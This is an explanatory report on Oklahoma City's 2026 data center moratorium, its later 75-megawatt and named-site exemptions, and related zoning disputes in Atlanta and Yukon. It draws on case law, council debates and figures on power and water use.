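# Oklahoma City's data center moratorium and Atlanta's Adair Park data center dispute, 2026

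## How US cities decide where data centers may be built

On April 21, 2026, the Oklahoma City Council voted unanimously to stop taking applications for new data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind websites, cloud services and artificial intelligence. Eight days earlier, a neighborhood body in Atlanta had voted 105 to 87 against letting the company Digital Realty build one in Adair Park, on land where the Atlanta council had banned data centers in 2024. Both disputes were about zoning, the local law that sets how each piece of land may be used.

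### Zoning

American cities get their power over land use from state statutes, which give them part of the state's police power, its general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. In *Moratorium Nation*, a survey of local pauses on data centers and energy projects, Bommarito (2026) traces the zoning statutes of all fifty states to a model act that the US Department of Commerce first printed in 1924. In 1926 the Supreme Court upheld zoning in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* and set a standard that still favors cities. If reasonable people could disagree about whether a zoning classification is valid, judges defer to the council.

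A zoning code has a map, which divides the city into districts such as residential, commercial and industrial, and a text, which lists the uses allowed in each. If the text allows a use without conditions, the owner may build "by right", meaning that officials have little or no discretion to refuse plans that meet the written standards. Kassir (2026) notes in *A Question of Fit* that many places allow data centers by right in industrial districts, sometimes under standards that predate the industry's growth. A city council that dislikes such a proposal may therefore have no vote on it.

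Other codes do not mention data centers at all. Oklahoma City sorts land uses into categories called use units, and in April 2026 it had none for data centers, according to a memorandum from the city manager to the council (Freeman, 2026). Data centers are hard to classify because a large one looks like a warehouse, draws power like heavy industry and employs very few people. Bommarito found that local governments cited this difficulty more often than any other reason for a pause.

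An owner who wants to build something that the code does not allow on a site can ask for a rezoning, a city council vote that changes which uses are allowed on that parcel. The council usually moves the parcel from one existing district to another. If no existing district suits the project, the city can write one for it, called a planned unit development (PUD), with negotiated conditions on such things as building height, noise or landscaping. Mesa, Arizona, uses this kind of process for data centers, and applicants must show that the utilities can serve the site before the city approves it, according to Central Pines Regional Council's *Defining Data Centers* (2026).

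A special-use permit allows a particular use without changing the property's zoning district. The zoning code lists the uses that need a permit, and the city decides on each application separately and attaches conditions. Many codes use "conditional use" or "special exception" to mean much the same thing. The AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions* explains that the city can revoke the permit if the owner stops meeting the conditions.

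Unlike approvals for a single site, a zoning text amendment changes the code itself and so affects every property the wording covers. In March 2025, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, the center of the world's largest data center market, voted 7 to 2 to end by-right approval and require a special exception instead. The change exempted applications filed before February 12 of that year, according to GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026). DeKalb County, in the Atlanta area, drafted an amendment with buffers, cooling requirements and impact studies, but its commissioners voted it down in June 2026, according to Great Plains Institute's *Aligning Data Centers with Sustainability Goals* (2026).

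Most cities follow similar steps. Planning staff review the proposal. An appointed board, often called a planning commission, then holds a public hearing after published notice and makes a recommendation, and the elected council votes. In Atlanta, a proposal first goes to the local Neighborhood Planning Unit (NPU), one of 25 official citizen bodies that advise the city on zoning, before it reaches the appointed board, called the Zoning Review Board. The council doesn't have to follow the advice of either, though a lopsided vote against a project makes approval politically awkward.

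### Moratoriums, bans and exemptions

A moratorium is a temporary legal stop on accepting or processing applications for a kind of building, usually while the city writes rules for it. Under Bommarito's definition, the restriction must be temporary, accompany an active planning process, and address identified concerns. A restriction that fails any of these conditions is something else, such as a permanent ban or an indefinite delay, and the city has weaker legal defenses for it.

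The time limit matters because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property that it takes, and a regulation can restrict an owner so severely that it counts as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners argued that two successive moratoriums near Lake Tahoe, lasting about 32 months in total, were takings. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6 to 3, holding that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking. Courts must weigh the owner's economic loss, the owner's investment expectations and the character of the government's action. The majority also warned that pauses of more than a year deserve special skepticism. A council that declares a pause for study but commissions no study loses much of its legal protection, because courts expect the city to use the time.

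Most moratoriums are short, with a median of 365 days among those for which Bommarito had a numerical duration. Two states, Pennsylvania and Virginia, do not let local governments adopt moratoriums, which helps explain why Loudoun County, Virginia, amended its code instead.

A council enacts a ban by amending the zoning code, and the ban stays in force until a later council removes it. A ban may cover a whole city or county, but such bans were still rare in the summer of 2026. The National League of Cities had found only three permanent ones by August, in Marshall County, Indiana; Monterey Park, California; and St. Charles, Missouri, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Atlanta's ban covers only parts of the city. The Atlanta City Council (2024) prohibited data centers within half a mile of a high-capacity transit stop and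 in the special zoning district around the Atlanta Beltline, a loop of trails and redevelopment around the city's center.

When a moratorium has exemptions, the council normally writes them into the ordinance on the day it adopts the pause, for projects that had already applied. It may also let owners appeal on grounds of hardship. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* recommends both, because they make it harder for a developer to argue that the city has taken its property. But of the 348 moratorium texts that Bommarito analyzed, 77% had no exemptions, and 59% did not define the use they were stopping. Oklahoma City's ordinance exempts certain pending requests and allows appeals.

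A project exempted from a moratorium in this way can go through the city's review, but it still needs any rezoning or permit it needed before. Under a permanent ban, the owner is asking the council to change the law for one site, through the same hearings and votes as a rezoning. If the council agrees, the owner gains a right to build there that did not exist before. The council also has to consider whether other owners will then ask for the same change.

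### What the buildings are like

The Atlanta council defined a data center in 2024 as "a facility engaged in the storage, management, processing, or transmission of digital data." That covers everything from a company's server building to a campus of several hundred acres. Most modern data centers look like warehouses from the outside, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission. They hold servers, storage drives and network equipment, and have cooling machinery and backup generators. JLARC puts a small data center at 5 to 20 megawatts (MW) of electrical power and a larger one at 100 MW or more.

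An enterprise data center runs one organization's internal systems. Banks and insurers are typical owners, and the computers often sit on the company's campus or inside an office building. The National League of Cities' *Data Centers Fact Sheet* (2025) gives a usual size of 20,000 to 100,000 square feet. One exception is the National Security Agency's center in Utah, which has a 65 MW power supply. Gravel2Gavel's *Data Centers* classes it as an enterprise data center.

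Hyperscale data centers serve large cloud and AI companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They have no agreed minimum size. The Great Plains Institute sets the minimum at 100 MW, while Oklahoma City officials put it near 75 MW. Older hyperscale sites typically connected to the grid at 20 to 50 MW, according to Central Pines Regional Council, but utilities now receive requests for campuses of 300 to 1,000 MW.

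Colocation centers fall between these, and their owners rent space to many tenants. A carrier hotel is a building where many networks meet and exchange traffic. It also has many tenants, but they come mainly for the connections. Atlanta's best-known example is 56 Marietta Street, downtown. A company training an AI model can put its computers far from any city because a slight signal delay does little harm. A carrier hotel's tenants want to be near the other networks, so its developer competes for expensive central land that a hyperscale developer would seldom want.

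A megawatt measures the rate at which a building uses electricity, and in these disputes a data center's megawatt rating is the most it can draw at once. Drawing one megawatt all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours (24 × 365). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution equates 30 MW with the needs of nearly 23,000 homes, or about 770 homes per megawatt. At that rate, running at full load, a 75 MW facility uses as much electricity as about 58,000 homes, and a 1,000 MW campus as much as about 770,000.

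These comparisons are rough. The Great Plains Institute's conversion gives 1,000 homes per megawatt, and JLARC's gives about 400. Much of the difference is probably because JLARC started from a forecast of peak load, and households draw more power at the peak than their yearly average. Also, few data centers run at maximum power all the time.

Water use depends more on the cooling system than on the type of data center. Systems that cool by evaporation need constant refilling, while those that recirculate their water use little. JLARC obtained utility records for most of Virginia's data centers and found that the majority of buildings used no more water than an average large office building, about 6.7 million gallons a year. But in 2023 eleven buildings each used over 50 million gallons, and one used 243 million, or about 670,000 gallons a day. Central Pines Regional Council puts the upper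 end at several million gallons a day. JLARC's figures are for single buildings, and a campus can have many. Low-water cooling methods can use more electricity, and the power plants that supply it often need water too.

Bommarito puts the continuous noise from cooling equipment and generators outside a hyperscale building at 75 to 85 decibels, a figure that is hard to interpret without the distance to the listener. JLARC found that the sound was rarely loud enough to break a noise ordinance and that a large majority of data centers drew no complaints. But the sound is a constant low hum, and some neighbors told the commission that it affected their well-being. Ordinary noise rules handle it poorly because councils wrote them with parties and barking dogs in mind.

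A typical data center of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers once it is running, around half of them contractors. Construction employs up to about 1,500 people at its peak but lasts only 12 to 18 months. Fifty jobs is not many for a council that hopes to see shops, housing or a factory on the same land.

### The national setting

By the end of April 2026, Bommarito had counted 222 local moratoriums in 30 states, including 24 in Georgia and four in Oklahoma. About 207 of the 222 mentioned data centers. Of those with a recorded date, 130 came from the first four months of 2026, compared with 59 from all of 2025. The total includes proposals and pauses that had already ended, and Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* data page (2026) lists 148 as in force. Figures from a second tracker were much lower. Deseret News (2026) cited it for a count of 69 active moratoriums that April, and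 Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* cited it for a count of 50. The rapid growth is therefore more certain than the exact number. Some places put the question to voters. Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (2026), published by Ballotpedia, covers the elections of November 3, 2026. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers, including five full bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 measures favoring them, including four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of these 40 results were non-binding. The remaining measure was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for certain developments. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a CNBC count that puts the contests in 10 states, and neither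 Oklahoma nor Georgia was among them.

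## Oklahoma City stops accepting data center applications

By the end of April 2026, four governments in Oklahoma had adopted moratoriums on data centers, and Oklahoma City was the last of them. The Seminole Nation adopted its moratorium on March 7, Tulsa on March 25, and the small city of Pawhuska on April 14, according to Bommarito's *Oklahoma Moratoria* (2026). Oklahoma City Manager Craig Freeman asked the council to introduce and adopt the ordinance at a single meeting. Every council member and Mayor David Holt voted for it, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma City leaders approve data center moratorium* (2026), a public radio report.

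### What the ordinance stopped

Freeman's memorandum to the council gives the ordinance's full title, which names each of its parts. The main part stopped the city from accepting new applications for rezonings or permits, including building permits, if approval would let an owner build a data center, expand one or use property as one. Because this covered building permits as well as rezonings, it also affected owners who already had the right zoning and lacked only a building permit. The word "expansion" extended the moratorium to data centers already running, and "use" extended it to plans to fill an existing building with servers. Pawhuska's moratorium began with a plan to put an 8 to 10 MW AI data center in an abandoned warehouse near an elementary school.

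The next part exempted "certain pending rezoning requests." City of Oklahoma City's *Oklahoma City Council approves moratorium on new data centers* (2026) and press reports confirm that there were two, both on the city's far western edge. Hoodline's *OKC Council Looks To Slam Brakes On Data Center Boom* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of local television reporting, identifies them as PUD-2105 and PUD-2124. Norman, a city just south of Oklahoma City, instead based its exemption on filing date in a draft with almost the same title. City of Norman's *Ordinance No. O-2526-70* applies only to applications that owners file after it takes effect.

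According to Hoodline, owners who thought the moratorium should not apply to them could appeal to the Board of Adjustment, which can grant a variance, meaning permission to depart from a zoning rule, to an owner who shows hardship. Oklahoma cities must have such a board to enforce a zoning code, according to a legal summary from the Oklahoma Bar Association. The city code, in City of Oklahoma City's *Administrative Bodies and Officials*, also lets the board correct errors in the planning director's decisions and grant special exceptions. But special exceptions are only for uses that the code lists, and it did not list data centers. An owner could therefore probably argue only hardship or that the planning director had made a mistake, perhaps by treating a project as a data center when it was something else. Norman's draft allows appeals on the same two grounds, and it permits a variance only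 to relieve "an unnecessary hardship" and only if the purpose of the moratorium is still met.

The appeal process matters partly because an Oklahoma owner can take a Board of Adjustment decision to district court. Owners can't appeal a refusal to rezone in the same way, because the courts treat rezoning as lawmaking. Judge Romang (1974) explained the difference in *Tulsa Rock v. Board of County Commissioners of Rogers County*, in which a quarry company had skipped the board. The company could still sue to have the zoning declared invalid, but the court deferred to the county on that question. In May 2026, council member JoBeth Hamon argued that owners who wanted special treatment should go to the board, not the council, according to KGOU's *After pausing data center development, OKC city council adds exemptions* (2026).

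Oklahoma City ordinances normally take effect 30 days after the council passes them. The council can skip the wait by declaring an emergency, which takes seven of its nine votes, counting the mayor's. It did so for the moratorium, which began the same day. Otherwise, developers would have had a month to file applications before it took effect.

The moratorium was due to end on December 31, 2026, or earlier if the council adopted zoning rules for data centers. It would therefore have lasted at most 254 days, well under the one year beyond which the Supreme Court had advised special skepticism of moratoriums. Fieldcamp (2026) reported in *City Council extends pause on new data centers through end of 2027* that the council later extended the pause through December 2027, taking it past the one-year mark. Apart from the emergency declaration, the ordinance ends with a severability clause, under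 which the rest of the ordinance would normally stay in force if a court struck down one provision, such as the exception for the two pending cases.

### A zoning code without a category for data centers

Freeman argued in writing for the pause on the grounds that large data centers were taking up more land, the zoning code had no use unit or rules for them, and the city needed time to study their effects on water, electricity, noise and infrastructure. At the meeting, Freeman added that several applicants had been talking to staff about data centers of various sizes, some approaching hyperscale. Freeman said the pause would let the city be "strategic and consistent" in how it treated them, according to Oklahoma Energy Today's *Data center moratorium in OKC*.

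Consistency was a concern because the city had been making separate rules for each project. It had no category for data centers, so it had handled its few existing ones as planned unit developments, according to Oklahoma City Free Press' *City Council puts hold on data centers to study electricity, water use* (2026). That cannot be true of every data center in the city, since Holt guessed at the same meeting that there were dozens of small ones, but it is true of the large new proposals. The applicants for PUD-2105, for example, asked the city to replace agricultural zoning and an older planned unit development on North Frisco Road with a new district written for the project, according to Oklahoma Energy Today's *OKC data center rezoning request delayed until January* (2025). In the two pending cases, Hoodline reports, planning staff pressed for larger setbacks from neighbors, tighter limits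 on generator testing, lower noise levels at the property line and restrictions on cooling with drinking water.

This approach works reasonably well for an occasional project. Staff can fit the conditions to the site, and the council can still refuse the project because a planned unit development is a rezoning.

Case-by-case negotiation works less well when several large applications arrive together. Staff have to negotiate noise limits and water rules separately for each project, and two similar data centers can end up with different rules because one applicant bargained harder. Later applicants can then ask for the easiest terms any earlier applicant got. The council also votes on one project at a time, although all of them together strain the water system and the power grid.

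Still, none of this forced the city to approve anything. The council could have kept refusing rezonings while staff wrote the rules, though that would have used staff time and been somewhat unfair to applicants. The lack of a zoning category for data centers is a bigger risk on land where the existing zoning might already allow one. If staff decide that a data center most resembles a warehouse or a light industrial building, the owner may be able to build there by right. The stop on building permits therefore probably protected Oklahoma City more than the stop on rezonings did. Tulsa had a related problem because it had classified data centers as low-impact manufacturing and industry in 2024, and it adopted its moratorium partly to reconsider that choice.

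Planning Director Geoff Butler told the council that much of the work was already done. Lawyers, planners and utility staff had researched the subject, partly through the earlier planned unit developments. Butler said they still had to turn those separate sets of conditions into something that "would apply generally to all data center applications." Staff had "a draft of a draft ordinance" and had planned to bring it forward that summer.

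Butler's account helped the city legally because it showed that planning was under way. It also suggested that the pause might end well before December. The ordinance would have expired once the council adopted data center rules, but it was still in force when the council extended it in November.

The city could have adopted the rules as a separate amendment or as part of a complete rewrite of its zoning code, which it had been working on for years. The city's *Code Update Phase 2* describes a 2021 survey for the rewrite, which more than 1,400 residents answered. Their main concerns were housing, traffic, walkable areas and open space, flooding and the preservation of existing buildings. The city had begun the rewrite for other reasons and only later added data centers to it.

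### The hearing

Only two members of the public spoke on the item, according to Native News Online (2026). Taylor Sanchez spoke for Honor the Earth, an Indigenous-led environmental group that had also campaigned for Tulsa's moratorium. Sanchez called the growth of hyperscale data centers a "public health disaster" and said proposals were appearing across Oklahoma faster than regulators and researchers could assess them.

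Sanchez's main evidence on health was a recent settlement between Amazon and residents of northeast Oregon. The residents said the company's data center had raised the level of nitrate, a pollutant, in well water that wastewater had already contaminated. Amazon admitted no guilt, so the settlement does not establish that the data center caused the harm. Its relevance to Oklahoma City would depend on how a proposed data center cooled its equipment and where its wastewater went. The case is a fair reason to study the question before approving large projects, which was all the council had to decide that day, but it is weak support for the word "disaster."

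Sanchez also objected that developers were approaching city and tribal officials with non-disclosure agreements, which kept residents from learning about projects in time to respond. The Seminole Nation, also in Oklahoma, had recently adopted its moratorium after a startup asked it to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a letter of intent for a data center on Seminole land. Sanchez saw a city moratorium as one of the few protections communities had, because state and federal lawmakers were offering so little.

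The other speaker was Trevor Francis, chief executive of the technology company 46 Labs. Francis operated a data center on the Expand Energy campus, the former Chesapeake Energy headquarters, and ran the campus's central plant, which helps cool its buildings and needed work before the summer. Francis asked the council to delay the moratorium for two weeks so the company could file for its permits.

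Freeman answered that the ordinance, as written, should not affect the plant, but Francis was not sure that anyone could separate the plant from the data center. The project also included an expansion of the data center, the Free Press reported, and the ordinance covered expansions. Francis said the plans had already been through a zoning hearing and the permits were due for approval within weeks. Francis added that the data center would take no power from the public grid and would recirculate its cooling water. If so, it would have put little strain on the utilities the city wanted to study, but the ordinance made no exception for such projects.

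### Whether a delay would have brought a rush

Holt rejected the two-week delay. "You're going to have a thousand data centers apply in the next two weeks," the mayor said. The number was an exaggeration, but his concern seemed reasonable because developers were already talking to city staff. Whether they would have rushed to file depends on what they would have gained by applying.

In Oklahoma, filing an application generally does not lock in the rules in force on that day. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Oklahoma's *Bankoff v. Board of Adjustment* (1994), which concerned a proposed landfill in Wagoner County. The county board refused a permit in 1986, and a trial court found the refusal arbitrary. While the county's appeal was pending, the county changed its zoning so that the landfill could not go ahead.

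The justices began from the rule that an owner has no vested right in a property's existing zoning. A vested right is one that later changes in the law cannot remove. The law does not protect a "mere hope" of developing the land. They noted that in most states, even an owner with a permit gets a vested right only after spending substantial money, or making some other serious commitment, in reliance on the permit or the old zoning.

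The landfill's backers won anyway, but their position was unusually strong. They had a state health permit and a favorable court ruling, and had spent $800,000. The landfill would already have been operating if the county's appeal had not automatically paused the trial court's order. The justices ruled for the backers on grounds of fairness, without deciding whether they had a vested right, and called the decision a narrow exception.

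A later case shows that an application gives little protection without those advantages. In January 2003, a company leased land in the town of Fitzhugh to quarry limestone. The town had no zoning restrictions then, and the company applied for a state mining permit that June. The town banned quarries before the permit became final. In *Material Service Corp. v. Town of Fitzhugh*, Judge Hetherington (2014), writing for the state's Court of Civil Appeals, held that the company had never gained a vested right to mine, because merely pursuing a permit does not create one. The company also argued that fairness entitled it to protection because it had spent about $349,000. The court was not persuaded that the company had spent this money in reliance on the lack of zoning. The company had spent some of it on a portable rock crusher before signing the lease, and some after learning that the town's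 leaders wanted to stop the quarry.

A developer who hurried to file in Oklahoma City during a two-week delay would have been in a weaker position than the quarry company. A rezoning application would have secured nothing, because the council could still have voted no and the courts would have upheld any fairly debatable decision. A building permit would have offered more protection, but the developer would have had to obtain it and then spend heavily before the moratorium began, and two weeks is very little time for that on a large project. The developer would also have known that the moratorium was coming, which makes it hard to claim good-faith reliance on the old rules. City of Norman's *Consideration of Adoption, Rejection, Amendment, and/or Postponement of Ordinance O-2526-70* (2026) includes the city attorney's warning that new rules may not reach a project once the city has issued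 permits and the owner's rights have vested.

On the law alone, Holt's reply was overstated. Francis, whose plans were nearly ready for permits, was probably best placed to use the two weeks.

Holt's case was stronger on practical grounds. The ordinance stopped "new" applications, and a developer who had filed during the delay could have argued that theirs was no longer new. The council's exception for two projects already under review weakens that argument, because the council would hardly have needed it if the moratorium did not apply to pending applications. But the exception also gave other developers a reason to file during the delay, since they could then have asked the council for the same treatment. Even unsuccessful requests would have taken staff time away from writing the new rules.

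Instead of delaying the start date for everyone, the council could have helped Francis by keeping it immediate and exempting permits for work at existing data centers. This would have given new developers no extra time to apply. But the council would have had to write the exemption during the meeting, with no time to check who else it would cover.

### Data centers of every size

Francis's problem arose because the first version of the ordinance covered any data center, although Freeman's memorandum was about "large-scale" ones. A bank that wanted to enlarge its server building faced the same moratorium as the developer of a 1,000 MW campus.

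Mayor Holt told the council that cases like Francis's were not what it had in mind. He contrasted a "very limited use data center" with "$50 billion data centers serving the international data business," and said that smart people could find a way to tell them apart within two weeks. The distinction is harder to draw than he suggested, because a small data center can still serve outside customers. Norman's draft limits water use instead of size. It stops only data centers with evaporative cooling that would use more than 250,000 gallons of drinking water a day, so a very large data center could go ahead if it recirculated its water, however much electricity it used.

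Holt preferred to pause everything first and sort out the details afterward. He said in an interview that apparent national models for regulating data centers kept collapsing. The council adopted the broad text on the understanding that it would amend it within weeks. Members also expected to discuss a zoning category for data centers, which could have ended the moratorium early.

The amendment took four weeks, and on May 19 the council voted 7 to 2 to let data centers of up to 75 MW apply again and to exempt two named sites, one on the Expand campus, according to *City Council's data center exemptions raise questions of favoritism* (Oklahoma City Free Press, 2026).

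## The 75-megawatt exemption and the two named sites

The amendment of May 19, 2026, let owners in Oklahoma City apply again for data centers with an electrical load of up to 75 MW. It also exempted two properties by name: the data center that Scale Datacenters runs on the Expand Energy campus, and 7725 Connect, a development at 7725 West Reno Avenue that houses the Rack59 data center. Mayor Holt, who proposed the changes, called them "common-sense exemptions," according to OK Energy Today's *Oklahoma City offers data center exemptions*. Council members JoBeth Hamon and James Cooper voted against them. KGOU reported that the council then held a separate vote to put the amendment into effect immediately.

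City lawyers intended existing data centers to keep operating as usual. Owners could apply to build a new data center or expand an existing one only if the load stayed within the limit.

The exemption restored only an owner's right to apply. City Manager Freeman told the council that the amendment "does not exempt from the permitting or zoning that's required." Camal Pennington, who voted for the amendment, said it was "a comfort" that projects would go through the regular process, "which allows the public to be heard."

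But a building permit normally involves no public hearing. Trevor Francis, chief executive of both Scale and 46 Labs, had said in April that the campus plans needed only permits. If that was right, Pennington's reassurance meant little for that site.

### Why the city chose 75 MW

Lauren Lembo Kelliher, of the city's legal department, said the city wanted to exempt enterprise data centers, which Kelliher described as "the blinky lights and the wires and everything that go to support my business," Oklahoma City Free Press reported. The city also wanted to keep hyperscale data centers under the moratorium, and its lawyers cited experts and other laws that put the minimum size of a hyperscale center at 70 to 100 MW.

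State legislators had been using similar thresholds. Governor Kevin Stitt had just signed House Bill 2992, which protects other customers from the cost of supplying very large electricity users, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Boles, Green Applaud Governor for Signing Bill Protecting Consumers* (2026). The April version of the bill applied to new data centers that add 75 MW or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *Proposed Legislation Pending in Oklahoma State Legislature* (2026). A bill that failed in the same session would have stopped construction of data centers of 100 MW or more until November 2029.

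A threshold of 75 MW is reasonable for defining a hyperscale data center but far too high for a limit meant for enterprise data centers. At full load, a 75 MW facility uses as much electricity as about 58,000 homes at the Atlanta newspaper's rate. Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* equates 369 MW with about 300,000 homes, which would put the figure for 75 MW at 61,000. The Virginia audit commission's more cautious rate gives 30,000. For a local comparison, Tinker Air Force Base (2026) reported that a power plant able to generate up to 96 MW opened there in February. One data center at the limit would use more than three quarters of that output.

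A local bank or hospital would probably not need 75 megawatts for its own records. Even the National Security Agency's data center in Utah would fit under that limit.

The city's best-known data centers are not enterprise facilities either. Hoodline lists TierPoint, Lumen, Rack59 and MIDCON, all of which offer colocation. The council may have had good reasons to exempt them too, since they were already in business and some of their tenants are presumably local firms. But Kelliher's explanation did not cover them, and a council member thinking only of payroll servers would have underestimated how much the amendment exempted.

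A lower limit would have fit the explanation better. Savannah, Georgia, drafted a moratorium that classifies data centers of 10 MW or more as large-scale. The Virginia commission's range for small data centers ends at 20 MW. In Oklahoma City, a 20 MW limit would probably have exempted nearly every enterprise data center while keeping most larger projects on hold.

The city could also have exempted enterprise data centers of any size based on their use, but a limit in megawatts is easier to apply. An exemption by use would have required staff to define enterprise data centers in a code that did not yet define data centers at all, and to check whose data the computers were handling.

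The 75-megawatt exemption doesn't account for water or noise, which Freeman had cited in writing as reasons for the pause. A 70 MW data center with evaporative cooling could apply under the amendment. Norman's draft, which limits water use instead, might have stopped the same building.

### Whether a developer could split a large project

OK Energy Today describes the amendment's 75 MW limit as applying to the load associated with a new data center or an expansion. That suggests the city would measure each project separately rather than the site's total load. On this reading, the owner of a 70 MW data center could ask to add another 70 MW, even though the expanded facility would total 140 MW. A developer who wanted 300 MW could propose four 75 MW buildings, and staff would have to decide whether the four applications were really for one project.

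Other governments have tried to settle this in advance. House Bill 2992, in its April form, counted the load of each facility or the combined load behind a single point of interconnection, where a site connects to the grid, so four buildings sharing one connection would count together. A developer might get around this by building a second connection, but that is expensive.

Little Rock, Arkansas, proposed classifying a data center as hyperscale if it draws more than 75 MW from the grid, occupies more than 250,000 square feet, or has more than one principal building under common ownership or control on a single parcel. The multiple-building test is aimed at projects split into smaller buildings, though it would also cover a site with just two small buildings, and an owner might avoid it by dividing the land. The floor-area test would cover some large facilities that draw little from the grid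 because they generate their own power.

Splitting a project to qualify for the exemption would have been difficult in Oklahoma City. The large new proposals needed rezonings, so the council would have seen the plans and could have refused them. A utility asked to supply four neighboring buildings would also want to know their combined load. The risk was greater on land that was already suitably zoned.

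Perhaps a bigger weakness is that the amendment set no limit on the total power demand of exempt data centers. Ten unrelated 70 MW data centers would together draw 700 MW without anyone having split a project. Whether that demand comes from one owner or ten makes little difference to the power grid or the water system.

### The two named sites

*Oklahoma City data center sells fully leased* (Fowlkes, 2025) reported that Scale bought its building on the campus from the gas producer Expand Energy in May 2025. The building has 82,000 square feet and dates from around 2013, according to *Cerebras*, a page in Baxtel's data center directory. Scale reopened it in September 2025 for Cerebras, a company that makes unusually large AI chips. It has room for more than 300 of Cerebras's computers, which run AI models for customers. Though small, it is a commercial AI data center, the kind of business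 that the April moratorium was supposed to give the city time to study. Oklahoma City Free Press put its load at 10 MW in May, so even if the city counted the whole site, Scale could have added another 65 MW under the general exemption.

Rack59's building on West Reno Avenue supplies computing capacity to AI and streaming companies. Its 40 MW substation is well within the 75 MW limit, but the company's website gives a capacity of up to 175 MW, more than twice the limit, with what it calls "recycled power". It is unclear what "recycled power" means or how much of the 175 MW exists today.

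Francis's claim in April that the campus data center would take no power from the public grid seems to have been at least partly about the future. Oklahoma passed a law in 2025 that lets large users build their own power plants, but most of the data centers announced in the state planned to work with utilities (Bennett-Steele, 2026, *Some data centers are building their own power plants*). In October 2026, five months after the vote, Scale was investing in an off-grid plant for the campus (Bennett-Steele, 2026, *Oklahoma City data center campus invests in off-grid power plant*). According to Baxtel's page, the Cerebras facility matches all the power it uses with renewable energy. This is weak evidence that the building was off the grid, because companies often say this when they buy ordinary grid power and pay for an equal amount of renewable generation elsewhere. A plant on the campus would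 reduce demand on the utility, but it could bring noise to the neighborhood, and exhaust too if it burns fuel.

His other claim, that the cooling water would recirculate in a closed loop, is plausible, since Baxtel describes a system that pipes liquid directly to the chips. But a closed loop only carries heat away from the computers. If the campus's central plant then releases that heat through cooling towers, water evaporates there and must be replaced. City staff could ask about this when they reviewed the plans, which is a decent argument for letting Scale apply.

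### The charge of favoritism

Francis's employees and business partners packed the council chamber on May 19. OK Energy Today estimated the crowd at 150, and Francis said nearly all of them worked in connection with the campus buildings. They included staff from Scale; Tailwind, a Dallas-based company that Francis represents in Oklahoma City; and Milford, which supplies data center equipment. Francis told the council that there were a few hundred people outside "that have created jobs in the last 12 months" and that "we have invested $250 million in the city."

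Both figures are Francis's own. Data centers need few workers once they are running, so most of the people he brought were probably engineers, builders and suppliers. Their work depends on new construction, so an eight-month pause would threaten it even if the campus kept running.

Council member Cooper was unmoved by the crowd. "I could fill this room with my students," he said, or with Ward 2 residents who shared his concerns. The turnout showed that the moratorium affected jobs, but it was weak evidence of what the rest of the city wanted, because nobody had organized the other side.

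Hamon objected to naming properties at all. "Where does that stop?" she asked, imagining another owner requesting the same treatment the following week. She also raised the legal risk of exempting two properties that had no active application. The exception in the April ordinance was easier to defend because it covered projects that had already entered the rezoning process, which anyone could check. No such test explains why the council picked these two sites in May.

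Freeman and Kelliher both implied that the planned expansions at the two sites would stay below 75 MW. If so, the general exemption already covered them, and the council did not need to name them. If an expansion might exceed 75 MW, naming the site could matter a great deal, and the discussion of small business systems was irrelevant.

A more innocent explanation is that the owners wanted certainty. On the campus, a named exemption saved staff from having to separate the central plant from the data center. At Rack59, it would have prevented an argument over whether the existing capacity counted toward the limit. Oklahoma City Free Press nonetheless reported that the reasons for choosing these two sites "were not immediately clear," and officials said little at the meeting that explains the choice.

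Hamon's alternative was an appeal to the Board of Adjustment, which the April ordinance already allowed. She wrote on Instagram that the two owners could have gone there but "used their labor force and personal connections" to pressure council members. The labor force was visible, but she gave no details of the connections, and the published accounts of the vote do not document any.

The board would have been a fairer route in some respects. Each owner would have had to present evidence at a hearing, and the board would have judged it by a standard that applied to everyone. Francis would have had a good case on the central plant, since Freeman had said publicly that the ordinance should not affect it. To expand the data center, Scale would have had to show hardship, and wanting a larger building is not normally enough, so it might well have lost. The council may therefore have given the two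 owners something that the board would have refused.

Edmond, a suburb to the north, took a middle course in its own moratorium. Its city council hears appeals itself and may exempt an owner "for good cause shown", which is easier to prove than hardship, if the moratorium's purpose is still met (City of Edmond, 2026). Under a similar rule, Oklahoma City's council could have helped Francis, but he would have had to argue for his own project, and the next owner could have used the same procedure.

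Holt essentially repeated his April defense that the council never meant to stop cases like Francis's. Freeman and Pennington stressed that the two sites still had to go through zoning and permitting. That meant the council had not approved the expansions, but it did not address Hamon's complaint about who got the chance to apply and how. Her argument on that point was stronger, even if the general 75 MW exemption would have let both owners apply anyway.

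No new building permit for either site had been reported by early December 2026. The city may still have issued one, because permits for work at existing buildings seldom make the news. In October, Scale was still developing the campus, reusing existing buildings and investing in the power plant.

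## The Beltline Energy campus that the moratorium did not cover

The April moratorium exempted pending rezonings, including one for a project far larger than either site the council named in May. Beltline Energy, an Atlanta developer unconnected with the Atlanta Beltline trails, wanted to build a hyperscale campus on Oklahoma City's far western edge. The land crosses the boundary with Yukon, a suburb of about 27,300 people, so Beltline needed the agreement of both city councils. Oklahoma City controlled the zoning on its side. Yukon owned the land on its side and had treated wastewater that might cool the computers.

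### Yukon's land sale

Yukon's council acted first, voting 4 to 1 in 2025 to sell 184.5 acres near Highway 66 and Frisco Road for $15.8 million, or about $86,000 an acre, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center proposed in Yukon*. The buyer was a company registered at Beltline's Atlanta address. The council also voted 3 to 2 to add a section on data centers to the city code.

The vote did not complete the sale. City Attorney Roger Rinehart said the buyer would withdraw if the city could not provide enough water, and Mayor Brian Pillmore said the two sides would negotiate a water agreement before closing. Council member Rodney Zimmerman pointed out that the electric utility, Oklahoma Gas and Electric (OG&E), also had to be able to supply the site.

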